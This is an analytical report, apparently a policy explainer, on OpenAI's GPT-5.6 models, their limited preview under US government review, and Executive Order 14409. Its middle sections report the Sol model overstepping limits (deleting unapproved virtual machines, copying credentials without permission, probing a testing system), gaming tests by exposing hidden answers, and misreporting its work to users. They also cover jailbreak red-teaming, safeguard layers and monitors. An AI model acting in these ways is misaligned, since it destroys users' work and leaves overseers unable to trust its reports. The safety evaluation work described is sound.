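The results that mattered most to the US government came from CAISI and are not public. Miller (2026) reported on 9 June, in *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns*, that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. If the report is accurate, it would explain why the results have not been released.

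The closest public substitute is the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which compares the Chinese model with the "most cyber-capable" American ones, which it doesn't name. On average, the American models completed 28.5 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones and gained full control in 20 of the 41 ExploitBench cases. Sol was probably among them, since its result on The Last Ones, seven of ten, matches the best one the two institutes mention.

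### Did Terra and Luna belong in the same group?

The limited preview covered all three models, but the evidence for restricting Sol was much stronger than for Terra or Luna. In exploit writing, Terra was only slightly ahead of GPT-5.5, which anyone could already buy, and Luna was behind it. These scores gave officials worried about a Mythos-level model little reason to restrict either one. The strongest evidence for caution about Terra and Luna comes from SEC-Bench Pro, where both beat GPT-5.5 at finding flaws, but Terra was still more than 13 points behind Sol and Luna more than 22.

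OpenAI ran its VulnLMP trials on Sol and applied the result to the smaller models. If the strongest model falls short of Critical, weaker ones should too, but Sol's results give no grounds for assuming that the weaker models share its dangers. Irregular, AISI, SecureBio and the other outside testers in the system card also examined only Sol, so their findings provide little evidence about Terra and Luna.

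Terra came close to Sol only in self-improvement. On OpenAI's combined index of AI research tasks, Sol scored 57.9%, Terra 56.3%, Luna 41.9% and GPT-5.5 41.7%. Terra beat Sol at speeding up the training of a small language model. But OpenAI rated all three GPT-5.6 models below High in this area, and the government's reported concern was hacking.

Price is a better argument for holding back the smaller models. Luna costs a fifth as much as Sol per token, and OpenAI's analysis of likely threats includes small groups with moderate skills and little money that attack many poorly protected targets. Such groups might prefer a cheaper model because they could afford more attempts. However, OpenAI did not give this reason for holding back Terra and Luna, or any other reason specific to them.

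### The disputed time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, tried to estimate how long a software task Sol could complete by itself. Its measure, the 50% time horizon, is the length of task that a model completes half the time, expressed in human working time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that a model with a ten-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that would take a person ten hours, not that the model runs for ten hours.

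The attempt largely failed because Sol cheated so often. METR (2026) detected a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. In some cases Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal hidden tests, and in one it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. The result then depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
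|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the test's reliable range |

The estimates vary so widely because they depend heavily on a few long tasks. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data left for several of the most informative tasks. Counting those attempts as failures assumes that Sol could not have solved the tasks honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with work it did not do. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, so news reports that quote 11.3 or 270 hours as Sol's ability give the number more weight than METR did.

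METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the Critical level for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI shared, so the conclusion is only partly independent. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication. METR said the review did not change its conclusions, but warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

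### When agents overstep

Cheating was part of a wider problem. An AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps using files and tools, may do things the user never approved, even when the user is honest. OpenAI studied this by taking records of its own staff's coding sessions, stopping them partway, and letting Sol and GPT-5.5 continue in a simulation. An automated monitor then graded the result from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data or switching off monitoring.

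Sol took grade 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI said they remained rare. It described three incidents from its own use of the model:

- A user allowed Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, deleted three others without asking, and may have destroyed unsaved work.
- Sol wrote in a research draft that it had computed and checked an equation when it had not.
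- To keep a job running, Sol searched for stored login credentials and copied them to another machine without permission.

OpenAI attributed the increase largely to Sol's greater persistence. The model tends to assume that an action is allowed unless someone has clearly prohibited it. OpenAI advised users to supervise Sol on long coding tasks. It found no grade 4 behaviour, meaning misconduct that forms part of a broader plan.

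AISI found cheating in every model it examined. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as an action outside the task's scope or against its rules that serves as a shortcut to the goal. The Decoder gave the rates from AISI's chart as 12.6% of test runs for Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 7.8% for Mythos Preview. OpenAI's July system card had reported AISI figures that put Sol below GPT-5.5, at 12% and 15%. Sol was therefore not clearly worse than GPT-5.5 in AISI's tests, although it was in OpenAI's simulation.

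Sol went further in one case, in which AISI had accidentally set up a task that was impossible to solve. Sol ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach the testing system, and this set off a security alert. OpenAI later disclosed that Sol was also involved in two of 19 events in which models went beyond the permitted scope of an AISI evaluation that began on 25 July. Another company's models accounted for the other 17.

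Asking a model about its conduct is not a reliable check. AISI found that models often did not admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Sol often played down such shortcuts in its messages to the user while calling them cheating in its written reasoning. Monitors with access to that reasoning therefore did much better than those with access only to actions or final answers.

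METR was somewhat reassured because Sol's misconduct was fairly obvious and OpenAI had noticed and reported it, which suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* cited a finding that may weaken this reassurance. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, found that Sol voiced a suspicion of being tested in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. Sol may have been less aware of the tests, or its awareness may have been harder to detect.

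### Five layers of safeguards

OpenAI observed that a serious cyberattack takes a model dozens or hundreds of steps. A jailbreak that works only once is therefore of limited use, because the attacker would need a new one for every step. So the company concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks, and layered its safeguards so that a request that gets past one still meets others.

In the first layer of safeguards, OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to refuse prohibited help even when users disguise their purpose. The rules allow security lessons, debugging and human-directed searches for flaws. They prohibit malware and linked attacks on other people's live systems. They also restrict long, independent searches for flaws, which defenders may have good reasons to run. In OpenAI's tests without the other safeguards, Sol resisted long, adaptive jailbreak attempts about as well as GPT-5.5.

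Automatic classifiers form the second layer. A fast one checks whether a conversation concerns hacking or dangerous biology. For Sol and Terra, OpenAI added a new type that examines the numbers the model computes internally while producing an answer. If those numbers suggest that harmful text is coming, the system pauses the answer before the user sees more of it. Luna has only the older type, which shows that OpenAI did not consider the three models equally risky.

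A larger reasoning model then reviews the flagged conversation in context. It decides whether the answer falls into a prohibited category, and either withholds it or lets it continue. This third layer is slower than a classifier but better suited to cases where an attacker and a defender use the same technical terms. OpenAI can update some of these checks without training new classifiers.

OpenAI tested the classifiers and the reviewing model together. In the June version, they caught 81.6% of high-risk cyber examples and 94.8% of the biological ones. OpenAI had deliberately filled the test with difficult and borderline cases, so the share missed in ordinary use could be quite different, but these misses help explain why it did not rely on these two layers alone.

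The fourth layer works at the account level. Repeated attempts from one account to link several exploits look more suspicious than a single question about a software flaw, which may be innocent. OpenAI's systems can pass such an account to a deeper automated review or to human staff. The company may then tighten the account's restrictions, ask the user to apply for vetted access, or suspend or ban the account. Businesses that build products on the API can attach an identifier to each of their own users, which lets OpenAI act against one person without cutting off the whole business.

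The last layer is differentiated access, which varies how much of the model's ability a customer can use. It relies on Trusted Access for Cyber and a similar programme for biology researchers. OpenAI still monitors members of both programmes and blocks the most dangerous kinds of help. The programmes were separate from the limited preview, which determined who could use the model at all.

### 700,000 hours of automated attacks

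Before the preview, OpenAI used its own models to search for universal jailbreaks. The search used computing time equivalent to more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, on a single Nvidia A100, an older AI chip.

OpenAI then tested whether the best jailbreak it had found was useful for real hacking tasks, because some jailbreaks get past the safeguards but also make the model less capable. It used CyberGym, the test on which GPT-5.5-Cyber had scored well. With blocking switched off, Sol solved 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so the jailbreak barely reduced Sol's ability. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10% of the tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards.

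That zero applies to only one attack. OpenAI acknowledged that some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and said it aimed to make them slow and costly to find. AISI, which knew far more about the safeguards than a real attacker would, found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the general release and expected to find more.

### The cost in blocked work

OpenAI warned in June that the safeguards might refuse some legitimate requests and would delay others while the system reviewed them. Security work was especially likely to be affected, because a defender who reproduces a flaw to repair it can at first look like an attacker. One purpose of the preview was to find out whether customers could still do their normal work.

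The problem came mainly from the outer layers. In biology, for which OpenAI published comparable figures, training had made Sol less likely to refuse harmless questions. It wrongly refused about 1% of a test set, compared with about 8% for GPT-5.5. The tradeoff was that slightly fewer of its answers to dangerous questions were safe: 94.3% in the most severe cases, down from 95.8%.

By the general release, OpenAI had become more cautious about cybersecurity. Sol's safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models. That figure does not separate attacks from legitimate work that resembled them, and OpenAI conceded that the safeguards could inconvenience harmless users. It also argued that blocking too much is itself a security risk, because defenders lose time while attackers switch to other models, including ones they can download and run without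 supervision.

OpenAI gave ordinary users a button in ChatGPT and Codex that sends a blocked request to a less capable model. This may be enough for a programmer whose harmless question triggered a classifier, but a defender who needs Sol's full ability to examine a difficult flaw has to apply for Trusted Access.

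## What did the executive order provide for?

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 outlines, in about a page, a plan for releasing the most capable AI models in stages. The government would see a model first, then selected organisations would use it, and wider release would come later. Agencies had until 1 August to turn the plan into a working procedure, but GPT-5.6 was already on general release by 9 July.

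Most of the rest of the order concerns defence against hackers. According to the Federal Register text, section 2 gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening government computer systems. The Treasury had the same 30 days to set up a clearinghouse through which officials and companies would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes.

### Which models count

Clause 3(a) directs agencies to build a classified benchmarking process to measure how good AI models are at hacking, and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Only cyber abilities count toward that threshold. OpenAI also rated all three GPT-5.6 models High for biology, but that rating could not bring a model under the order.

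The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) share the design work. They must consult the White House chief of staff, whom the National Cyber Director represents, among others. In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, the think tank CSIS took the chief of staff's role as a sign that the White House was putting political expertise ahead of technical expertise.

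The director of the NSA makes the final decision on the threshold. He must first consult the National Cyber Director, the science adviser, the head of CISA and, where appropriate, other officials from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department. The list omits the Treasury and Commerce, although Commerce's CAISI was already testing frontier models. The order is less clear about who applies the threshold to a particular model. Clause 3(b) leaves that to "the Federal Government", but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) assumes that the NSA director decides this too.

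If so, the same official writes the standard and judges who meets it. The Federation argued that nobody outside would then be able to catch mistakes. It proposed using government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, with the agencies still making the final decision. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute worried more about abuse. In *Trump killed his own AI order* (O'Brien, 2026), he said that so much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic. His concern had some basis, because the NSA belongs to the department that had blacklisted Anthropic.

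A secret test is harder for developers to train for, but it also makes planning difficult. Agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers only "as appropriate". The day after the signing, Chris Lehane of OpenAI asked at what point a model reaches the threshold and whether officials could set criteria for it.

### Early access and trusted partners

Under the voluntary framework in clause 3(b), a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days, under rules that protect its trade secrets and guard against leaks, theft and misuse by insiders. The developer and the government then choose together which trusted partners will get the model early.

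News reports, including O'Brien's, generally described the 30 days as a review before public release. The order's text puts them earlier, before release to "other trusted partners". The law firm Fenwick pointed out in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the public usually has to wait for the partner stage to end as well. The order doesn't limit how long that stage can last. If a developer gave officials the full 30 days and then spent two weeks with its partners, the public would get the model 44 days after the government did.

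Section 3 also does not specify what happens if officials find something alarming. It contains no pass mark, no procedure for extending the 30 days and no step at which the government approves a public release.

The partners' early access is supposed to promote "secure innovation" and help protect critical infrastructure. Section 2 mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users of covered frontier models, but the order contains no criteria for choosing the partners. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine listed partner selection among the open questions, along with the legal protections a developer would have during early access. In October, the Federation of American Scientists was still asking the government to publish criteria based on the work an organisation does.

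### The clause against licensing

Under clause 3(c), officials cannot use section 3 to make companies get a licence, a permit or any other advance approval from the government before they develop, publish or distribute a new AI model. This limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers that departments hold under other laws. Ten days after the order was signed, the Commerce Department used one such power, export control, against Anthropic.

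### How 90 days became 30

The administration had considered much stronger measures. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, publicly suggested licensing AI models much as the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. According to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), the options in early May included a formal government review, while some officials wanted the government to see new models first but have no power to block them.

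By 20 May, the draft followed the weaker option, a voluntary framework with up to 90 days of government access. Gold reported in *Trump could sign AI executive order as soon as Thursday* that some AI companies wanted about 14 days instead. An industry source also asked whether developers could still share a model with allied governments for those governments' own safety tests while US officials had it. The Information reported that cloud providers, chip companies, security firms and banks had joined the AI developers at the National Cyber Director's briefing on 19 May.

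The long period suited officials who wanted to do more of the testing themselves. CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security* quotes a former federal official who said the companies had done "a lot of hand holding" in earlier evaluations, explaining what they expected their models to do. The official said agencies now felt ready to examine models without that help.

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May in front of technology executives, but called off the ceremony a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that he disliked "certain aspects" of the text and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that he had spoken to David Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta between the previous evening and that morning. Semafor reported that opponents of the order also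 had allies in the National Economic Council and the vice president's office. OpenAI supported the draft.

Sacks objected that AI companies were already cooperating with the government, that a review could slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary system might later become compulsory, according to Politico reporting cited in Gizmodo's *Here’s the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*. Politico also reported a more mundane explanation for the cancellation: several chief executives could not attend and planned to send deputies.

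Politico's sources divided the administration into three camps, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Sacks wanted as little interference as possible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wanted tighter restrictions on models such as Mythos. Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted companies to voluntarily give the government a first look. WIRED's *The Trump Administration Is at War With Itself Over AI Regulation*, by contrast, described the Pentagon as having a secondary role in the drafting.

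WIRED also placed Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, in Wiles's group. He was one of the order's main supporters, and his office was reportedly among the first to act on its ideas when it helped make the request to OpenAI a few weeks later.

Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross revived the order with some help from executives at several of the largest AI companies, who told officials that models would keep getting more powerful and that the White House could not put off a decision forever. On Monday 1 June, Wiles and Bessent attended a White House meeting that Sacks joined by phone. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that Trump approved the order that night and aides finished the text on Tuesday morning. He signed it the same day without a ceremony.

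Gizmodo had published the full May draft, which makes it possible to compare the two versions. They are almost identical. The lobbying firm BGR identified two notable differences, both in section 3:

- The maximum period of government access fell from 90 days to 30.
- Agencies now had to consult the Commerce Secretary, acting through the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. The draft had named only the director, whose institute is part of Commerce and includes CAISI.

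Davis Wright Tremaine considered only the shorter period a substantive change. However, the other edit gave Lutnick a formal role in designing the system. According to WIRED, he had played little part in the drafting despite his interest, partly because CAISI already gave him early access to new models.

Stopping the ceremony gained Sacks little beyond the shorter 30-day limit. The May draft already called the framework voluntary and contained the clause against licensing, word for word. In *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), a source told Axios that Sacks had secured the 30-day limit and kept the framework voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory, and that he and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the clause. Sacks and Baasch may have won the clause and the voluntary framework earlier in May. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vice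 President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had delayed the order but lost the larger fight.

Altman wrote on X that the order "gets the balance right". But on the day of the signing, OpenAI published a policy paper that differed from the order on one important point. It wanted CAISI, a civilian office, to evaluate frontier models instead of the NSA. Lehane argued that CAISI had the necessary "sophisticated testing" and already worked closely with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026).

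### The timetable and GPT-5.6

OpenAI began and ended the limited preview within the 60 days that agencies had for designing the review.

| Days after signing | Date (2026) | Executive Order 14409 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 June | Trump signs the order | Not yet announced |
| 24 | 26 June | Agencies are still designing the framework | Limited preview begins |
| 30 | 2 July | Deadline for the clearinghouse and other section 2 measures | Limited preview continues |
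| 37 | 9 July | Agencies have 23 days left | General release |
| 60 | 1 August | Deadline for the benchmarking process, threshold and framework | On general release for more than three weeks |

The government's request resembled the order's plan, although the framework was unfinished. Officials learned what GPT-5.6 could do before the launch, and a small group of trusted partners then used it before the public could. OpenAI told the government which organisations were taking part. The concern was hacking, which is the only danger section 3 covers.

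The threshold was unfinished, though, so the government had no agreed way to decide whether GPT-5.6 belonged in the system. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, which compares it with one rival product instead of measuring it against a standard. A threshold might also have covered some of the three models and not others, since clause 3(b) lets a developer ask about each model individually, and Terra and Luna were much weaker than Sol at writing exploits. Because the threshold is classified, outsiders cannot check whether any of the three would have reached it.

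The testing did not follow the order's design either. Axios reported that CAISI did the testing and that OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI got the civilian tester it had asked for on 2 June, and companies kept some of the involvement that the former official had hoped to end. The most likely explanation is that CAISI already had testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, while the NSA's new process was not finished. The order's rules on confidentiality and intellectual property were also unfinished, so any protection for OpenAI's secrets had to come from other arrangements.

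A full 30 days of government access before 26 June would have begun on 27 May, six days before Trump signed the order. The order allows shorter periods, so the timing of the request does not conflict with it. The source who spoke to Axios said OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic withdrew its models on 12 June. That suggests at least two weeks of contact, but does not show when officials first got access to the model.

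The largest gap was that the order sets no deadline for ending the limited preview. Altman told staff he hoped to release GPT-5.6 a "couple of weeks later", but no rule obliged the government to finish by then. Even if the framework had been ready, the 30-day limit would not have helped OpenAI's customers, because it applies to the period before trusted partners get a model, and the customers' wait came after that.

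## How were the partners chosen, and what happened before the general release?

OpenAI sent the US government a list of organisations it wanted to admit to the limited preview, and the government gave feedback. Company executives described this process on 26 June, according to Roytburg and Nolan and to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. The executives told WIRED they could not share details of how the White House was approving customers.

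### Shared with the government, or approved by it?

Altman told staff in a memo of 25 June that the government would be "approving access customer by customer during this preview period", which implies that officials could keep a customer out. OpenAI's announcement, however, described the partners as organisations "whose participation has been shared with the government", which taken alone suggests that OpenAI chose them and then told officials who they were.

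The memo is probably the better guide, because Altman wrote it for his own employees and Tech Brew noted that The Information had reviewed it. The account of his question-and-answer session a day earlier is weaker evidence, because it depends on two unnamed people. Roytburg and Nolan also reported that OpenAI said the government had to clear customers first. OpenAI's public wording is accurate, since sending a list is the first step in getting it approved, but it leaves out the government's reply.

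OpenAI has not said whether officials rejected or added any names, how long they took, or which office replied. Their "approval" could therefore mean a quick look at a list of familiar companies or a background check on each one.

Quartz reported that in the same memo, Altman wrote that OpenAI had told the government this arrangement was "not our preferred long term model". He wanted to work with officials and other companies on "a more sustainable approach for future releases".

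### About 20 organisations

The figure of 20 partners comes from Bloomberg, which reported launch details that OpenAI had shared with employees. Accounts of that report differ on how the partners got access to the model. The Stack wrote that all 20 had access through Amazon's Bedrock, while Quartz described Bedrock as one of the routes. Quartz's version fits better with OpenAI's announcement, which mentioned only the API and Codex.

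Twenty partners was a small number by recent standards. Nearly 200 had early access to GPT-5.5 before its launch in April. On the day the GPT-5.6 preview began, the government also let Anthropic supply Mythos 5, a comparable model with fewer safeguards, to more than 100 US institutions, so the model's danger cannot fully explain why OpenAI's list was so short. Officials had already reviewed one list of Mythos users, which may have made Anthropic's second list easier to approve.

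OpenAI did not identify the partners or say what kinds of organisations they were, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. If Amazon's Bedrock service delivered the models, Amazon was involved, but it was not necessarily one of the 20 partners.

Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) quoted three developers who described using GPT-5.6 before its general release: Pietro Schirano, who runs MagicPath AI; Theo Browne, who runs the chatbot platform T3 Chat; and the investor Matt Shumer. Nobody has confirmed that any of them were among the 20.

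Schirano wrote that he had been testing the model "for months", so his access began well before the limited preview. Browne mentioned a time when "we lost access to 5.6", but gave no date or reason in the quoted post. OpenAI may have cut off some early testers when the government's limits took effect.

OpenAI and the government published no criteria for choosing partners. Roytburg and Nolan reported that critics worry officials can favour some companies over others without such criteria or an appeal process. A company left off the list would not know whether officials had turned it down or OpenAI had never proposed it, so it could not tell whom to complain to.

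Some partners may also have received versions with weaker safeguards. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* listed such versions as available to approved organisations during the preview. OpenAI was less explicit in its June system card, describing its existing trusted-access programmes mainly as a way to reserve the most sensitive abilities for vetted users after the general release.

### The promised expansion

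WIRED reported that OpenAI planned to add customers, including some international partners, in the week after the announcement. That would have been between 29 June and 3 July.

The clearest evidence of an expansion is from the evening of 7 July, when OpenAI wrote on X, "We're expanding preview access globally now", according to Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026). In the same post, OpenAI announced the public launch for 9 July. OpenAI either missed its original date for expanding access or had already added some partners without announcing it.

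The post gave neither the number of new partners nor their countries. Anyone admitted on 7 July had the models only two days before the public did, so foreign organisations that had to wait until then gained very little from the promise. Foreign access was sensitive at the time; Anthropic was still negotiating access to Mythos 5 for its own partners abroad.

### Tests by private companies and the British government

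Outside testing of the safeguards started more than three weeks before the limited preview. On 3 June, the day after Trump signed the executive order, OpenAI gave four private red-teaming organisations access to GPT-5.6. They spent more than a month looking for universal jailbreaks. OpenAI described their work in the July system card but did not name them.

OpenAI gave these testers a version of the API that behaved like the finished product but also displayed information hidden from real attackers. This included the classifiers' labels and the written reasoning of the model that reviews flagged conversations. A tester whose attack failed could therefore see which safeguard had stopped it and adjust the next attempt.

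If an attack produced prohibited answers to several different test requests, OpenAI tried it on longer hacking tests, CyberGym and ExploitBench, to see whether it still worked over many steps. OpenAI gave the highest priority to blocking attacks that still worked. It wrote that it had dealt with everything these four organisations found before the launch.

Britain's AISI had similar access and could also read the exact wording of OpenAI's rules. It often developed universal jailbreaks within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, apparently without making it less capable. After each round, OpenAI tried to reproduce and block the reported jailbreaks. It had done this for all of AISI's specific findings by the launch, and kept a team ready to respond to new jailbreaks after the release.

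OpenAI's own testing plan may also help explain why the preview lasted 13 days. On 26 June, Roytburg and Nolan reported that human testers would spend two more weeks on the models before launch. The government's review may therefore have added little to the wait after that date, although OpenAI could have planned its testing around the time it expected the review to take.

### CAISI's tests and the experts in Washington

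Much less is public about the US government's own tests, and nearly all of it comes from a single unnamed source who spoke to Axios. That includes CAISI's role and the visit of OpenAI's technical experts to Washington, where they still were on 7 July.

The testing probably began before the preview. Axios described the testing before the release as "additional", and had earlier reported that the White House had been able to preview the model's abilities. But some of the testing was apparently unfinished on 24 June, when, according to one unnamed source, Lutnick was still seeking assurance that the government had tested the model thoroughly. He was well placed to get that assurance because CAISI is part of his department.

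The source did not describe the tests. CAISI may have measured how well the models could hack, tried to break their safeguards, or done both. It had experience with safeguards, having examined those of Anthropic's Fable 5 only weeks earlier. It is also unclear whether CAISI tested Terra and Luna or only Sol.

OpenAI had been more open about CAISI in April. The GPT-5.5 system card lists a section on CAISI's cyber evaluation in its table of contents, next to sections on Irregular and AISI. The cyber chapter of the July card for GPT-5.6 again includes results from Irregular and AISI, but none from CAISI. The omission is consistent with reports that CAISI was told to stop publishing such evaluations.

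As a result, outsiders can learn more about a foreign government's findings on GPT-5.6 than about the US government's. They also cannot tell whether CAISI found a problem that OpenAI then fixed, or only confirmed what the company had already reported.

### The talks with Lutnick and Bessent

The evidence for high-level talks is firmer because Altman described them himself. In a CNBC interview on 9 July, he spoke of a "collaborative back and forth" with top officials, including Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, in the weeks before the release (Smillie, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*, 2026). Lutnick and Bessent had also dealt with the dispute over Anthropic's models.

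Altman said OpenAI made "many changes" during the discussions but did not say whether they were to the models, their safeguards, the list of partners or the launch plan. He also did not say which changes officials had asked for and which OpenAI would have made anyway. Nextgov described any changes to the models themselves as "unclear". It had asked OpenAI for more information but had not received an answer when it published its report.

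Outsiders could judge Anthropic's new classifier on its merits because the company had described it and its drawbacks after its own negotiations, but they could not judge OpenAI's changes this way.

Altman said government testing is good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". The review of GPT-5.6 was fairly quick. Without the criteria or the list of partners, outsiders cannot judge whether it was fair, and OpenAI's own executives could not explain how the White House was approving customers.

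CNBC also asked Altman about press reports that OpenAI had offered to give the government 5% of its shares. He replied that there were "a lot of inaccuracies". Smillie did not link the reported offer to the talks on GPT-5.6.

### From the announcement to the release

On Tuesday 7 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch, citing the same unnamed person who had described CAISI's tests. OpenAI announced the release date late that night. The White House denied giving permission, but Smillie wrote that OpenAI itself said it had received a green light from US government leadership.

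On 9 July the public could start using the models without being on a government-reviewed list. The models also became available in the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026). Only the more permissive uses in cybersecurity and biology still required special approval, which had to come from OpenAI.

### What changed between the preview and the release

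OpenAI published a system card at the start of the preview and another at the end. Comparing them is the best available way to look for the "many changes".

| | Limited preview (26 June) | General release (9 July) |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use the models | About 20 partners at first | The public |
| OpenAI's judgement of the safeguards | Sufficient for the preview period | Sufficient for general availability |
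| High-risk cyber examples caught | 81.6% | 80.6% |
| High-risk biology examples caught | 94.8% | 94.8% |
| Option to retry a blocked request on a weaker model | Not mentioned | In ChatGPT and Codex |
| Trusted Access for Cyber, individual members | Identity check | Identity check and stronger account security |

The two cards contain no sign that OpenAI altered the models. Sol, Terra and Luna each have the same scores in both cards for refusing dangerous biology questions, and Sol has the same result on the capture-the-flag test. Either the models stayed the same or OpenAI reprinted the June results without repeating the tests.

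The systems around the models changed but did not become clearly better at recognising danger. The share of high-risk cyber examples they caught fell by one percentage point. They caught 74.9% of dangerous requests, up from 71.6%, and 79.8% of dangerous answers, down from 81.0%. These differences are small, and OpenAI did not explain them.

In July, OpenAI reported a tenfold increase in blocked cyber activity, a figure it had not given in June. It compared Sol with older models, not with the version its partners had used, so some or all of the increase may already have been in place when the preview began.

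OpenAI wrote in June that partners' feedback would help it make the safeguards less disruptive before the wider release. In July it said it was starting conservatively and would continue to reduce the effect on harmless users. In its account of the safeguards, OpenAI credits outside testers with specific improvements but does not mention any that came from the trusted partners. In any case, about 20 organisations could have told it only a limited amount about how the safeguards would affect the public.

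OpenAI also narrowed one of its claims. In the June card's discussion of cyber safety training, it wrote that models were better at finding and fixing flaws than at "exploiting those vulnerabilities in real attacks". In the July version, it changed the second half of the comparison to reliably carrying out autonomous, complete attacks on well-protected targets. The new wording doesn't rule out successful attacks on weaker targets, which AISI's tests had suggested were possible. But OpenAI kept the broader claim in the card's introduction.

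The terms of Trusted Access for Cyber became more detailed. The July card lists the work members may do in authorised environments, such as analysing malware and checking that a repair works. Individual members must switch on Advanced Account Security or lose access to the models that are best at hacking. This requirement may be older than the preview, because in June OpenAI referred readers to a separate announcement for the programme's details.

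In July, OpenAI added that it was taking further steps to restrict access for "high-risk entities and in high-risk jurisdictions", without naming any entities or countries. This closely matches the government's known concerns, and the risk of foreign access had also been a ground for the controls on Anthropic's models. Of the differences between the two cards, this one is the most likely to have come out of the talks in Washington, though OpenAI did not attribute it to them.

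## Was the request voluntary?

OpenAI had no known legal duty to do what the government asked, but refusing probably carried a real risk. The best evidence suggests that in June officials treated their approval of OpenAI's customers as necessary, though no known law required it. In July the White House denied that OpenAI needed its permission for the general release.

### The White House statement and clause 3(c)

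On 7 July, a White House official responded to a report that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light", telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies", and that any tests or meetings with government experts are voluntary.

The official relied on clause 3(c) of Executive Order 14409. Under that clause, section 3 does not authorize officials to create mandatory licensing or preclearance (a legal requirement to get the government's permission before releasing a product).

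Clause 3(c) does not stop officials from asking a company to hold a model back. Section 5(c) in the Federal Register text says the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so OpenAI could not have sued officials simply for breaching clause 3(c). The White House was right that the order required no permission, but the order does not show what officials would have done if OpenAI had refused.

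No other source of a legal duty is publicly known. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit suing for the government's records on AI reviews, wrote in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that OpenAI agreed to the limits "without any public order". OpenAI and the White House both describe the arrangement in terms inconsistent with a secret order, though one is conceivable because the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic was also private until Anthropic announced it.

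Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI negotiated "a private agreement" with the government in late June. It makes this claim "on information and belief", meaning the plaintiff believes it but lacks direct proof. If a binding agreement exists, OpenAI might have had to honour it after signing, but would still have been legally free to decline at the start.

OpenAI has said little about why it complied, beyond calling the limited preview the strongest path to a wider release. It did not respond when Cybersecurity Dive asked.

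### Did OpenAI have a real choice?

Critics argue that the request was effectively an order. Officials asked OpenAI to hold the model back less than two weeks after forcing a rival's models offline, and then approved its customers one by one.

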